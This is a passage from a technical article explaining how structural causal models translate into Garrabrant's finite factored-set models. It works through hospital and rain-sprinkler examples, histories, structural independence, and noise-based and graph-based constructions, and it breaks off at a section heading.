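# Translating structural causal models into factored-set models and back

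## Structural causal models and factored-set models

Structural causal models and factored-set models are two mathematical ways of describing a system whose variables depend on one another and on chance. A structural causal model (SCM) gives each variable a rule that computes its value from certain other variables and a random input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of the modern theory of cause and effect on these models and their graphs. A factored-set model arranges the set of all possible worlds in a grid, with one axis for each independent source of chance, and treats every function on the grid as a variable. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposed factored sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) as a different foundation for the kind of inference that Pearl does with graphs.

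### The parts of a structural causal model

Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, gives a definition equivalent to Pearl's. An SCM consists of

- noise variables U₁, …, Uₙ, whose values come from outside the model;
- named variables V₁, …, Vₙ, the quantities that the model is about;
- a structural function Fᵢ for each named variable, which computes Vᵢ from its own noise Uᵢ and from a chosen set of other named variables, the parents of Vᵢ.

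In symbols, Vᵢ = Fᵢ(Uᵢ, parents of Vᵢ). To get probabilities, one adds a distribution under which the noise variables are independent of one another. The model's graph has a node for each named variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. Mayer assumes that the model is acyclic, meaning that the arrows never form a loop.

A small hospital can serve as an example. S is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one. M is 1 if the patient gets a certain medicine, and R is 1 if the patient recovers. The noise U_S is a fair coin, and S = U_S. Doctors mean to give the medicine to severe cases only, but in one case out of ten they do the opposite, so M equals S unless the noise U_M takes the value 1, which it does with probability 0.1. The noise U_R is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and stands for the patient's general toughness. Recovery requires a certain toughness, which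 depends on S and M:

| | With the medicine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe case | U_R of 6 or more (50%) | U_R of 9 or more (20%) |
| Mild case | U_R of 2 or more (90%) | U_R of 3 or more (80%) |

The graph has the arrows S → M, S → R and M → R. Because it has no loops, one can compute S first, then M, then R. Substituting the functions into each other until each named variable is a function of the noise alone gives the reduced form of the model. In this form, M = 1 exactly when one of U_S and U_M is 1 and the other is 0.

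The intervention written do(M=1) in Pearl's notation replaces the structural function of M with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into M. The patient gets the medicine however severe the case is, while S still affects R directly and R still depends on M.

Once interventions are defined, an SCM can answer three kinds of question. An observational question is about the system as it runs, such as what share of patients who got the medicine recover. Nine in ten of these patients are severe cases, so the answer is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. Among patients who did not get the medicine, 74% recover, so a careless reader of the hospital's records would conclude that the medicine does harm.

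An interventional question is about the system after a change, such as how many patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone the medicine. Under do(M=1), half the patients are severe cases and half are mild, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Under do(M=0), the rate is 50%. The medicine helps, and it looked bad in the records only because doctors gave it to the sicker patients.

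A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a severe patient got the medicine and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? To answer this, we infer her noise from what happened, apply do(M=0), and run the altered model with the same noise. Since she recovered with the medicine, U_R must have been 6 or more. Without it, she would have needed a 9 or a 10, which are two of the five values still possible. The probability that she would have recovered is therefore 40%, twice the 20% for untreated severe cases in general.

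### Reading independence from the graph

We can answer some questions about which variables carry information about which others by using the graph without the functions or the probabilities. The criterion is d-separation (the "d" is for "directed").

Suppose two people in separate rooms each toss a coin, and a bell rings when the coins match. The graph is coin 1 → bell ← coin 2. The bell is a collider, a node that two arrows point into. The coins are independent, but once you know the bell rang, you can infer either coin from the other. Conditioning on a collider opens a connection that was closed. Conditioning on any other kind of node has the opposite effect. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, A and C are generally dependent, and conditioning on B closes the connection.

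Mayer states this as one condition. Two nodes are d-connected given a set Z if there is a walk between them along the arrows, with or against their direction, on which every collider is in Z and every other node is outside Z. Otherwise they are d-separated. A walk may pass through the same node twice, so the condition also covers a case that beginners tend to miss. If the bell wakes a dog, then learning that the dog woke also makes the coins dependent, because a walk can go from coin 1 to the bell, on to the dog, back to the bell and on to coin 2, with the dog as its only collider.

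A distribution fits a graph if each node is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (the Markov condition). By a standard theorem, two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that fits the graph.

The theorem covers only the nodes of the graph, and a graph may be unable to represent the independences exactly when one node is an exact function of others. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers X, their mean Y, and a noisy reading Z of the mean. Z is independent of X given Y, and it is also independent of Y given X, because X determines Y. If a graph's d-separations matched these independences exactly, the intersection property of d-separation would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together. But Z depends on Y, so no such graph on X,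 Y and Z exists. Such cases are common when one system is described at two levels of detail, such as the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles.

### Factored spaces

A factored space is a finite set Ω of possible worlds that is a Cartesian product of smaller sets, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, called its factors. Each world is a list with one entry from each factor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the function that returns the i-th entry the background variable Uᵢ. For example, two coins give the space {0,1} × {0,1}, with the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11.

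A probability distribution P factorizes over Ω if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its entries, P(ω) = P(ω₁) · … · P(ωₙ). Equivalently, the background variables are independent. If P factorizes, and the first coin shows 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, then P(11) = 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18. A distribution that puts half its weight on 00 and half on 11 does not factorize, because each coin's value determines the other's.

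A variable is any function on Ω. In the two-coin space, examples include "the first coin", "the coins match", "the number of ones" and the constant function. This space has four worlds and so supports fifteen variables, up to a renaming of values, with none of them privileged. A factored-set model is a factored space together with the variables of interest. Garrabrant and colleagues combine these variables into a single function O from worlds to possible observations. They call the pair (Ω, O) a model of an observed distribution if some factorizing distribution on Ω produces the observed one. Different worlds can yield the same observation, so the model has room for hidden structure. A space with a single factor can model any distribution, but such a model is of little use.

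The set of worlds alone does not determine the grid. Garrabrant counts four ways to factor a set of four elements, one with a single factor and three with two factors. For the two coins, the axes could be the first coin and the second, the first coin and whether they match, or the second coin and whether they match, since each of these pairs identifies a world uniquely. A set with a prime number of elements has only the single-factor factorization, while a set of eight has 1,681 factorizations and a set of twenty-four has more than 4 × 10²¹.

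### History

The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. With the two coins as factors, the first coin has history {1}, the variable "the coins match" has history {1, 2}, and a constant has the empty history.

There is always a single smallest set of factors that determines X. Suppose the factors in J determine X, and so do the factors in K. Let ω and ω′ be two worlds that agree on every factor common to J and K, and consider the hybrid that copies ω on J and ω′ everywhere else. The hybrid agrees with ω on all of J and with ω′ on all of K, so X has the same value in all three worlds. Hence the factors common to J and K are enough to determine X, and intersecting all the sufficient sets gives the smallest one. Garrabrant calls the function that builds such hybrids the chimera function. The argument relies on the hybrid being a world in Ω, which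 is always true when Ω is a full Cartesian product.

This guarantee can fail after conditioning. Let C = {00, 11} be the event that the coins match. Within C, the set {1} determines the first coin, and so does {2}, because the two coins are equal. There is no single smallest set of factors, because the intersection of {1} and {2} is empty and the empty set can't determine a coin that still varies in C. If we assign {1} to the first coin and {2} to the second anyway, the coins have disjoint sets of factors, which should mean they are independent, but in C each is a copy of the other.

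What went wrong is that the hybrid of 00 and 11 is 01 or 10, and neither is in C. The definition of conditional history therefore adds a requirement. A set J of factors counts only if it determines X within C and if, besides, C is a rectangle with respect to J:

C = C_J × C_rest,

where C_J is the set of combinations that the factors in J take in C, and C_rest is the same for the remaining factors. In other words, one may splice the J-part of any world in C onto the rest of any other world in C and stay inside C. Garrabrant and colleagues say in that case that J disintegrates C. The history H(X | C) is the smallest set that meets both requirements, and with the rectangle condition in place a smallest set always exists.

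For the matching coins, J = {1} fails because each coin takes both values in C, so C_J × C_rest has four worlds, while C has only two. Only the empty set and {1, 2} pass, so each coin has history {1, 2} given C. The variable "the coins match" is constant on C, so its history is empty. By contrast, the event that the first coin shows 0 is the rectangle {00, 01} = {0} × {0, 1}, and given this event the second coin still has history {2}.

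Mayer explains why the condition takes this form. If the factors in J are independent of the others given C, under probabilities that rule out no world, then the worlds in C must form a product, which makes C a rectangle. Conversely, if C is a rectangle, conditioning on it preserves any independence between the two groups of factors.

### Structural independence and structural time

Two variables X and Y are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. They are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z, H(X | Z=z) and H(Y | Z=z) share no factor.

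The histories may change with the value of Z. With three coins, let Y copy the second coin when the first shows 0 and the third coin when the first shows 1. Unconditionally, Y has history {1, 2, 3}. Its history is {2} given that the first coin shows 0, and {3} given that it shows 1. So Y and the third coin are structurally independent given the event that the first coin shows 0, but not given the first coin as a variable, because both have history {3} when the first coin shows 1.

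The central result of the theory links this bookkeeping to probability:

**X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that factorizes over the space.**

Garrabrant proved this theorem in 2021 and called it the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. It is the counterpart of the theorem on d-separation, with arbitrary functions on Ω in place of nodes. Independence means that P(x,z) · P(y,z) = P(x,y,z) · P(z) for all values, which holds trivially when z has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen one half of the theorem by showing that an independence is structural if it holds throughout some small open region of the factorizing distributions.

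The word "every" in the theorem matters because, when both coins are fair, the first coin is statistically independent of whether they match, even though the histories {1} and {1, 2} overlap. If the second coin instead shows 0 with probability 0.51, the coins match with probability 0.51 when the first shows 0 and 0.49 when it shows 1, so whether they match now depends on the first coin. (Garrabrant and colleagues give the same example but bias the first coin, which would preserve the independence as long as the second stays fair.) The two coins remain independent of each other however each is biased.

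A factored-set model also avoids the contradiction in the example of the list of numbers and its mean. Its factors are the numbers in the list and the error of the reading. Given the list, the mean is constant and has an empty history, so it is structurally independent of the reading. Given the mean, the reading depends only on the error and the list depends only on the other factors, so the two are structurally independent. With nothing given, the reading and the list share factors, so they are not. The model can represent all three facts because structural independence lacks the intersection property, which caused the contradiction.

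Histories also order variables. X is before Y in structural time if H(X) is contained in H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains something else. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the background variables become known one after another. If X is before Y, the value of X is always settled no later than the value of Y, whatever order the background variables come in. The first coin is strictly before "the coins match". Quite different variables can tie. For example, "the coins match" and "both coins show 1" have the same history {1, 2}, so each is before the other.

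The order can also be defined without histories, since X is before Y exactly when everything structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. Garrabrant takes this as a philosophical reason for calling the order time. The order corresponds to ancestry in a graph, and the definition includes no counterpart to the parent-child relation. The order also depends on the chosen grid. If the axes are the first coin and whether the coins match, then "the coins match" has a one-factor history and comes strictly before the second coin.

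### Origins, and a dictionary for the two notations

Pearl's method of causal inference can often work out from statistics which of two variables comes first. Garrabrant's starting point was that the method also needs a list of variables chosen in advance, which may be wrong even if the reasoning from it is sound. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of worlds and a distribution, and to consider every possible variable on that set. Most of those variables are exact functions of one another, which Pearl's basic method cannot handle. In May 2021, MIRI published *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of a talk on the new approach, in which Garrabrant names reducing existential risk through research on aligning advanced AI as his main motivation. The technical paper followed in September.

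That paper's basic definitions use partitions rather than random variables. A partition is a way of dividing the set of worlds into non-overlapping parts. *Factored Space Models* restated the theory in standard probability terms in 2024. According to its contribution notes, Matthias Mayer recast the ideas in the new form and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem, while Magdalena Wache worked out the relation to graphs and wrote most of the text.

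Mayer then extended the theory to infinite sets, where the rectangle condition is no longer enough. Mayer constructs a variable Z for which every event Z=z is a rectangle, yet conditioning on Z makes two independent inputs dependent. For SCMs, Mayer takes the noise variables as the independent family and extends the equivalence theorem to every variable that the noise determines, whether or not it is a node of the graph.

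Since results about factored spaces come in both notations, a dictionary is useful.

| Partitions (Garrabrant) | Random variables (Garrabrant and colleagues, Mayer) |
|---|---|
| Set S | Sample space Ω |
| Partition X of S | Variable X on Ω, without the names of its values |
| Part x of X | Event X=x |
| Factor b, itself a partition | Factor Ωᵢ, with its background variable Uᵢ |
| X is finer than Y | Y is a function of X |
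| Common refinement of X and Y | Joint variable (X, Y) |
| Indiscrete partition (a single part) | Constant variable |
| Partition X restricted to a subset E | Variable X given the event E |
| Chimera function applied to s and t | Hybrid of two worlds |
| History, a set of partitions | History, a set of indices |
| Orthogonal | Structurally independent |
| Before | Before in structural time |

Some differences between the papers can confuse a reader. Garrabrant writes the finer of two partitions as the larger one, contrary to the usual convention, because a finer partition distinguishes more. He requires every factor to have at least two parts, whereas a factor Ωᵢ may in principle have a single element. This makes no difference, since a single-element factor never enters a history. The letter C usually stands for a set of factors in Garrabrant's paper and for an event in the later ones. A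 partition groups worlds without labelling the parts, so a coin and the same coin with 0 and 1 swapped are two random variables but one partition. They have the same history in either notation.

### What a translation has to carry

SCMs and factored spaces both have a family of independent sources of chance, and the most obvious translation is to treat the noise variables as factors. But an SCM also has a short list of named variables with a function for each, and do(M=1) makes sense because M has a function to replace. In a factored space, "the patient recovers" and "the patient recovers exactly when the case is mild" are equally variables, and the definitions above don't provide a function to replace for either.

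How much this matters depends on the question. The 54% recovery rate among treated patients follows from the joint distribution of S, M and R, so any translation that keeps this distribution keeps the answer. The 70% rate under do(M=1) also requires a record of what setting M would change and what it would leave alone. The 40% for the one severe patient depends on exactly how her toughness enters the function for R, so two SCMs can give the same first two figures but a different third.

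Conversely, a factored space defines histories and an order in time for all functions of the worlds, but a graph with three nodes represents only three of those functions. What must a translation between the two preserve, and what can it omit?

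## Building a factored space from the noise variables

The most direct translation turns the SCM's noise variables into factors and treats the named variables as functions of those factors. It has three steps.

1. Take the product of the noise domains. If the noise variable Uᵢ has the possible values Ωᵢ, the factored space is Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. A world is then one complete setting of the noise.
2. Solve the structural functions in causal order, substituting the expression found for each parent into the functions of its children. This gives the reduced form.
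3. Read each function in the reduced form as a variable on Ω.

The noise variables are independent in the SCM, so the distribution factorizes over Ω. The probability of any combination of values of the named variables is the total probability of the worlds that produce it, as in the SCM. If O is the list of all named variables, (Ω, O) is a factored-set model of the SCM's observational distribution. The hospital model has two binary noise variables and a toughness score from 1 to 10, so its space has 2 · 2 · 10 = 40 worlds.

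The second step works only because the graph has no loops, so the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the noise. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) study graphs with loops in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. With loops, the equations may have no solution, as with X₁ = X₂ + U² and X₂ = X₁, which contradict each other unless U = 0. They may also have several, as with X₁ = X₂ − X₂² + U² and X₂ = X₁, where both variables can equal U or both can equal −U. A world then no longer fixes the values of the named variables, so they are not functions on Ω.

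### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A timer would start a garden sprinkler on half of all days, but a sensor keeps the sprinkler off when it rains. If the grass gets water from either source, it is still wet in the evening nine times out of ten. Let R, S and W be 1 when there is rain, when the sprinkler runs and when the grass is wet. The SCM has three binary noise variables:

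- R = U₁, where U₁ is 1 with probability 0.3;
- S = U₂ and not R, where U₂ is 1 with probability 0.5;
- W = (R or S) and U₃, where U₃ is 1 with probability 0.9.

The graph has the arrows R → S, R → W and S → W. Solving in the order R, S, W gives R = U₁, then S = U₂ and not U₁, then W = (U₁ or (U₂ and not U₁)) and U₃, which simplifies to W = (U₁ or U₂) and U₃. The factored space has eight worlds, each written as the values of U₁, U₂ and U₃ in that order.

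| World | R | S | W | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.035 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.315 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.035 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.315 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.015 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.135 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.015 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.135 |

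The grass is wet in the worlds 011, 101 and 111, so P(W=1) = 0.315 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 0.585. The reduced form gives the same number without the table. At least one of U₁ and U₂ is 1 with probability 1 − 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65, and 0.65 · 0.9 = 0.585.

We can find an unconditional history by testing the factors one at a time. A factor belongs to the history of a variable exactly when some two worlds that differ only in that factor give the variable different values. The worlds 001 and 101 differ only in the rain, 001 and 011 only in the timer, and 010 and 011 only in U₃. In each pair, W changes from 0 to 1, so its history is {1, 2, 3}. The same test gives {1, 2} for S and {1} for R. Rain therefore comes strictly before the sprinkler in structural time, and the sprinkler strictly before the wet grass, which agrees with the arrows.

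The eight worlds produce only five different combinations of R, S and W. The worlds 101 and 111, for instance, differ in whether the timer was on, which doesn't affect R, S or W on a rainy day. The space therefore holds more detail than the named variables. It supports 4,140 variables, up to a renaming of values, including the three named in the SCM.

S does not appear in the simplified expression for W, although the sprinkler is a parent of the wet grass. The table records in which worlds the grass is wet, but not how it became wet. If we replaced W's function with "exactly one of R and S is 1, and U₃ is 1", all eight rows would stay the same, because the sprinkler is never on when it rains. The two SCMs differ only in what would happen if someone forced the sprinkler on in the rain.

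### Independence on rainy days only

Suppose we know that it is raining. Four worlds remain, {1} × {0,1} × {0,1}, and they form a rectangle for any choice of factors. The sprinkler is off in all four, so S is constant and has an empty history. The grass is wet exactly when U₃ is 1, so W's history is {3}. Because the two histories share no factor, S and W are structurally independent given R=1.

On a dry day the remaining worlds, {0} × {0,1} × {0,1}, again form a rectangle, but now S = U₂ and W = U₂ ∧ U₃. Their histories, {2} and {2, 3}, overlap, so S and W are not structurally independent given R=0. The grass is wet on 45% of dry days overall, on 90% of dry days when the sprinkler ran, and on none when it didn't.

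D-separation on the graph cannot express this difference. A d-separation statement conditions on a node, whatever its value, so it can express "given R" but not "given that it rains". The graph also needs the arrow S → W because W depends on S on dry days, and two nodes joined by an arrow are d-connected no matter what else one conditions on. In work on graphical models, an independence that holds for some values of the conditioning variable and fails for others is called context-specific independence.

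When it rains, S is constant and therefore trivially independent of everything, but the timer U₂ still varies. Given R=1, U₂ has the history {2} and W has the history {3}, so wet grass on a rainy day is no evidence about the timer. On a dry day, wet grass is conclusive evidence about the timer, because only the sprinkler could have wetted the grass.

The rectangle condition matters when we condition on the sprinkler instead of the rain. Given S=1, it must be dry and the timer must be on, so only U₃ still varies. Given S=0, the possible values of (U₁, U₂) are 00, 10 and 11. These don't form a rectangle because 01 is missing, so the history of R, which is {1} without conditioning, becomes {1, 2} given S=0. Rain and the timer are now dependent, because if the timer is on and the sprinkler is off, it must be raining.

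### How far a history can reach

In the example, each variable's history consists of its own noise and that of its ancestors. In general, a named variable's history can't contain anything else.

Let Aᵢ be the set of indices of Vᵢ and all its ancestors. We prove that the noise variables with indices in Aᵢ determine Vᵢ by going through the named variables in causal order. If Vᵢ has no parents, it is a function of Uᵢ alone, and Aᵢ = {i}. Otherwise, suppose the claim holds for every parent Vⱼ of Vᵢ. Each parent and all its ancestors are ancestors of Vᵢ, so Aⱼ is contained in Aᵢ. The noise variables with indices in Aᵢ therefore determine all the parents of Vᵢ, and they include Uᵢ, so they determine Vᵢ. The history of Vᵢ is the smallest set of indices whose noise variables determine Vᵢ, so it lies within Aᵢ.

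The proof works only on the full product Ω. If we condition on an event, the bound can fail. In the earlier rain example, the history of R given S=0 included the noise of one of R's descendants.

The history can also be smaller than Aᵢ. The simplest case is when a structural function does not use one of its listed inputs. Bongers and colleagues avoid this by counting an input as a parent only if every equivalent function depends on it. Even under this stricter definition, the history can still be smaller in two other cases.

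One is cancellation. Write ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and consider the SCM

V₁ = U₁, V₂ = V₁ ⊕ U₂, V₃ = V₁ ⊕ V₂ ⊕ U₃.

Each function uses every input. But V₁ enters V₃ twice, once directly and once through V₂, and the two contributions cancel, leaving V₃ = U₂ ⊕ U₃. The history of V₃ is therefore {2, 3}, which excludes the noise of its parent V₁. So V₁ and V₃ are structurally independent, whatever the biases of the three coins, even though an arrow joins them in the graph.

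The other case involves combinations of parent values that never occur. Suppose the grass is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler runs, except that U₃ determines whether it is wet when both happen. The function for W uses U₃, but the sensor prevents both from happening together, so U₃ never affects W. The reduced form is W = U₁ or U₂, with the history {1, 2}, which does not include W's own noise variable, U₃.

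### The equivalence theorem for causal models

Mayer writes a causal model as a triple (U, V, F) of noise variables, named variables and structural functions, and calls it a probabilistic causal model once it has a distribution that makes the noise variables independent. The definition also requires all the variables to be functions on one common set of worlds, with the noise determining the named variables. The reduced form is therefore there from the start, and to translate the model into a factored-set model, we only have to leave out F. (Bongers and colleagues define an SCM by its functions and noise distribution alone, and the variables appear only when one solves the equations.)

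Mayer calls an acyclic probabilistic causal model purely probabilistic if each Vᵢ depends on its own noise Uᵢ. This has to mean structural dependence, because Mayer explains that Uᵢ "is needed to determine" Vᵢ, and statistical dependence would be too strict. For example, if V₁ is a fair coin and V₂ = V₁ ⊕ U₂, then V₂ is statistically independent of U₂, even though V₁ alone doesn't determine V₂. In terms of histories, the condition is that i belongs to H(Vᵢ) for every i. If it fails for some Vᵢ, then Vᵢ is a function of its parents alone.

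The sprinkler model is purely probabilistic. A model in which a temperature in Celsius is the parent of the same temperature in Fahrenheit is not purely probabilistic, because the Fahrenheit node does not depend on any noise of its own. Both nodes have the same history, so each is before the other in structural time, even though the graph has an arrow in only one direction.

The condition rules out such ties. Mayer shows that in a purely probabilistic model, if H(Vᵢ) is contained in H(Vⱼ) for two different named variables, then Vᵢ is an ancestor of Vⱼ. This follows from the bound on histories, because i belongs to H(Vᵢ), and therefore to H(Vⱼ), which contains only the noise of Vⱼ and its ancestors. The converse is false. In the model with the cancellation, which is purely probabilistic, V₁ is an ancestor of V₃, but H(V₁) = {1} is not contained in H(V₃) = {2, 3}. Garrabrant and colleagues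 get an exact match between ancestry and strict structural time when they build a space from the graph alone, using row factors.

Mayer's theorem for causal models starts from a probabilistic causal model with distribution P. U, V and F stay fixed, while the distribution varies over all those that make the noise variables independent and have the same probability-zero events as P. X, Y and Z can be any variables that the noise determines.

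**X and Y are independent given Z under all these distributions if and only if X and Y are structurally independent given Z, with the noise variables as factors.**

In the sprinkler example, varying the distribution means replacing 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 with any other numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem restates the general result about independent families, so it needs no separate proof. F matters only because it makes the named variables functions of the noise.

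The theorem on d-separation also quantifies over distributions, but over all those that fit the graph, which in effect lets the structural functions vary as well. Structural independence is the weaker requirement, because every choice of independent noise probabilities produces a distribution that fits the graph. So if two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third, they are independent given it under every such choice, and by Mayer's theorem they are structurally independent too. The construction therefore preserves every independence the graph implies. It may add others that come from the particular functions, such as the independence of V₁ and V₃ in the cancellation example.

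Mayer also applies the theorem to a small problem in causal discovery, or inferring causal direction from data. Suppose we observe two non-constant numerical variables V₁ and V₂ from an unknown causal model, and V₁ is independent of the sum Z = V₁ + V₂. Suppose also that this independence is not a coincidence of the probabilities, so that V₁ and Z have disjoint histories. Since V₁ = Z − V₂, the factors in H(Z) and H(V₂) together determine V₁, so H(V₁) lies in H(Z) ∪ H(V₂). Because H(V₁) is disjoint from H(Z), it lies entirely in H(V₂). Mayer concludes that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂. D-separation could not have used this independence, because Z is not a node of the graph.

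The last step requires the model to be purely probabilistic, a condition that Mayer's statement of the example omits. Without this condition, the conclusion can be wrong. For example, let V₂ = U₂ and V₁ = −V₂. Then V₁ + V₂ is always 0, so V₁ is independent of the sum under every distribution, but V₂ is the parent of V₁.

### Dependent noise

Some definitions of an SCM allow the noise variables to depend on one another. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022), for example, leaves out the independence assumption so that the noise can have a hidden structure. If we used such noise variables as factors, the distribution would not factorize, and variables with disjoint histories could still be dependent. We therefore have to write the dependent noise variables as functions of new, independent sources and use those sources as the factors.

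This is always possible for finitely many values, but not in a unique way. Suppose V₁ = N₁ and V₂ = N₂, with no arrow between them, where N₁ and N₂ are fair coins that agree 82% of the time. Each row of the table below gives independent sources that reproduce this behaviour.

| Independent sources | N₁ | N₂ | Structural time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fair), B (1 with probability 0.18) | A | A ⊕ B | V₁ strictly before V₂ |
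| A (fair), B (1 with probability 0.18) | A ⊕ B | A | V₂ strictly before V₁ |
| A (fair), B and C (each 1 with probability 0.1) | A ⊕ B | A ⊕ C | Neither before the other |
| One source with the values 00, 01, 10, 11 | First digit | Second digit | Each before the other |

In the third row, the coins agree when B and C are both 0 or both 1, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. All four rows give N₁ and N₂ the same joint distribution and leave the structural functions unchanged, so observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about V₁ and V₂ have the same answers in each. But the rows differ in their histories, and therefore in their order in time and structural independences. Because the coins are fair, V₁ is statistically independent of whether V₁ and V₂ agree. In the first row this independence is structural, since agreement depends on B alone. In the third row it holds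 only because A is fair, since V₁ depends on A and B while agreement depends on B and C. The SCM gives no reason to prefer one row to another, so whoever makes the translation must use further knowledge or choose arbitrarily.

There is no choice to make if the SCM already specifies the source of the dependence. Bongers and colleagues define SCMs with independent noise variables but let one noise variable enter several structural functions, and they interpret such a variable as an unobserved common cause. It can serve as a factor without any rewriting. It appears in more than one history, and the bound on a variable's history now allows any noise that enters the function of that variable or of one of its ancestors.

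*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) describes a standard form for variables with finitely many values, which can be used when one knows only which named variables share unobserved causes. The form puts any two named variables with a common unobserved cause in the same group. Each group has a single noise variable, independent of those of the other groups, whose value selects a response table for every variable in the group. A response table lists a variable's value for each setting of its parents. The sprinkler has one binary parent and so 2² = 4 possible tables, and the wet grass has two binary parents and so 2⁴ = 16. If the two had an unobserved common cause, their joint noise variable would need 4 · 16 = 64 values. This form can represent any dependence within a group, but it makes histories coarser. The sprinkler and the wet grass would both have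 the rain factor and the joint factor in their histories, so structural time would no longer place one strictly before the other.

A dependence between noise variables can affect counterfactuals even when no data could reveal it. Bongers and colleagues give an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. A coin flip X₁ decides whether a patient gets a treatment. The outcome X₂ is E₂ without the treatment and E₃ with it, where E₂ and E₃ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each patient shows only one of the two outcomes, so neither observation nor a randomized trial provides any information about ρ. Yet for an untreated patient with outcome c, the expected outcome with the treatment would have been ρc. (The paper has −ρc, apparently a sign error.) Making E₂ and E₃ separate factors would set ρ to 0 and so answer a counterfactual question that the data can't settle.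 To keep ρ, one can take independent normal variables A and B with mean 0 and variance 1 as the factors, and set E₂ = A and E₃ = ρA + √(1−ρ²) · B.

Mayer suggests avoiding rewriting in some cases by extending the theory to noise variables that satisfy only certain conditional independences, such as a chain in which each variable depends on the one before it. Mayer thinks it highly likely that this extension will work but does not prove it.

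### Continuous noise

Many SCMs have continuous noise, such as the normally distributed errors in a regression. The product of the domains and the reduced form work as before, but conditioning becomes harder. Suppose rainfall is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 millimetres, and the sprinkler delivers a random amount of water U₂ if less than 2 millimetres fall and nothing otherwise. Under the finite theory, we would find the history of the sprinkler's output separately for each exact amount of rain. But each exact amount has probability zero, and probability theory defines conditional probabilities given such values only up to changes on a set of probability zero.

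Mayer therefore defines the histories for all values together, up to the same kind of change. The history H(X | Z) becomes a function that assigns a set of factors to each world, with the same set for all worlds that share a value of Z. Given the rainfall, the sprinkler's output has the history {2} in worlds with less than 2 millimetres of rain and an empty history in the others.

This definition needs a reference measure to fix in advance which events have probability zero. The equivalence theorem then covers only the distributions that agree with the reference measure on which events these are. Finite spaces don't need this choice, because the uniform distribution is always available and gives every world a positive probability. Mayer replaces the rectangle condition with the requirement that the factors in the history be independent of the remaining factors given Z. Checking this under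 the reference measure is enough, because it then holds under all the distributions that the theorem covers.

Mayer's counterexample to the rectangle condition has two independent inputs, each drawn uniformly from two separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1, and a variable Z. Each relevant value of Z leaves four possible worlds, which form the corners of a rectangle. These corners come from four regions, and Z is slightly compressed in one of them, so one corner gets less weight than the other three and the inputs become dependent given Z. The inputs remain independent given Z under a different distribution, which puts equal weight on the corners of a single rectangle and none elsewhere, so no single history is correct for both distributions. Mayer conjectures that a history defined on events instead of worlds would work for all product distributions without a reference measure.

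## Building a factored space from the causal graph alone

The noise construction starts from the structural functions, which researchers often don't know. They may know which variables influence which, and how often each combination of values occurs, without knowing what the noise is or how it affects the variables. For this case, Garrabrant and colleagues give a construction that uses only the graph and the possible values of each node.

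The space has one factor for each pair of a named variable and a setting of its parents. We can call each one a row factor, because it corresponds to one row of the variable's conditional probability table. A row factor has the same possible values as its variable. A variable without parents has a single row factor.

A world is then a choice of one entry for every row. We find the values of the named variables in a world by working in causal order. Each variable takes the entry in the row that its parents' values select, or in its only row if it has no parents. In symbols, X_v(ω) = ω(v, a), where a is the setting of v's parents in the world ω.

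The rain example has the arrows R → S, R → W and S → W. Rain has one row, the sprinkler has two and the wet grass has four, which makes seven binary factors. S₁ denotes the sprinkler's row when R=1, W₁₀ denotes the grass's row when R=1 and S=0, and so on. The table shows one of the worlds and how probable a 1 must be in each row for the space to reproduce the distribution from the noise construction.

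| Row factor | Entry in one world | Does a variable use it in this world? | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | Yes | 0.3 |
| S₀ | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| S₁ | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| W₀₀ | 0 | No | 0 |
| W₀₁ | 1 | No | 0.9 |
| W₁₀ | 1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| W₁₁ | 0 | No | Any |

In this world it rains, so the sprinkler's state is the entry in S₁, which is off. The grass's state is then the entry in W₁₀, which is wet. The other four entries do not affect the outcome, so 2⁴ = 16 worlds have rain, no sprinkler and wet grass. Each of the eight combinations of R, S and W likewise occurs in 16 worlds, for a total of 8 · 16 = 128. The noise construction used only three factors and eight worlds, and only five of the eight combinations occurred in them.

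The gap between the two constructions widens quickly as a variable gains parents. A variable with ten binary parents has 1,024 row factors, but the noise construction can give it a single factor of its own.

### From distributions on the graph to distributions on the rows

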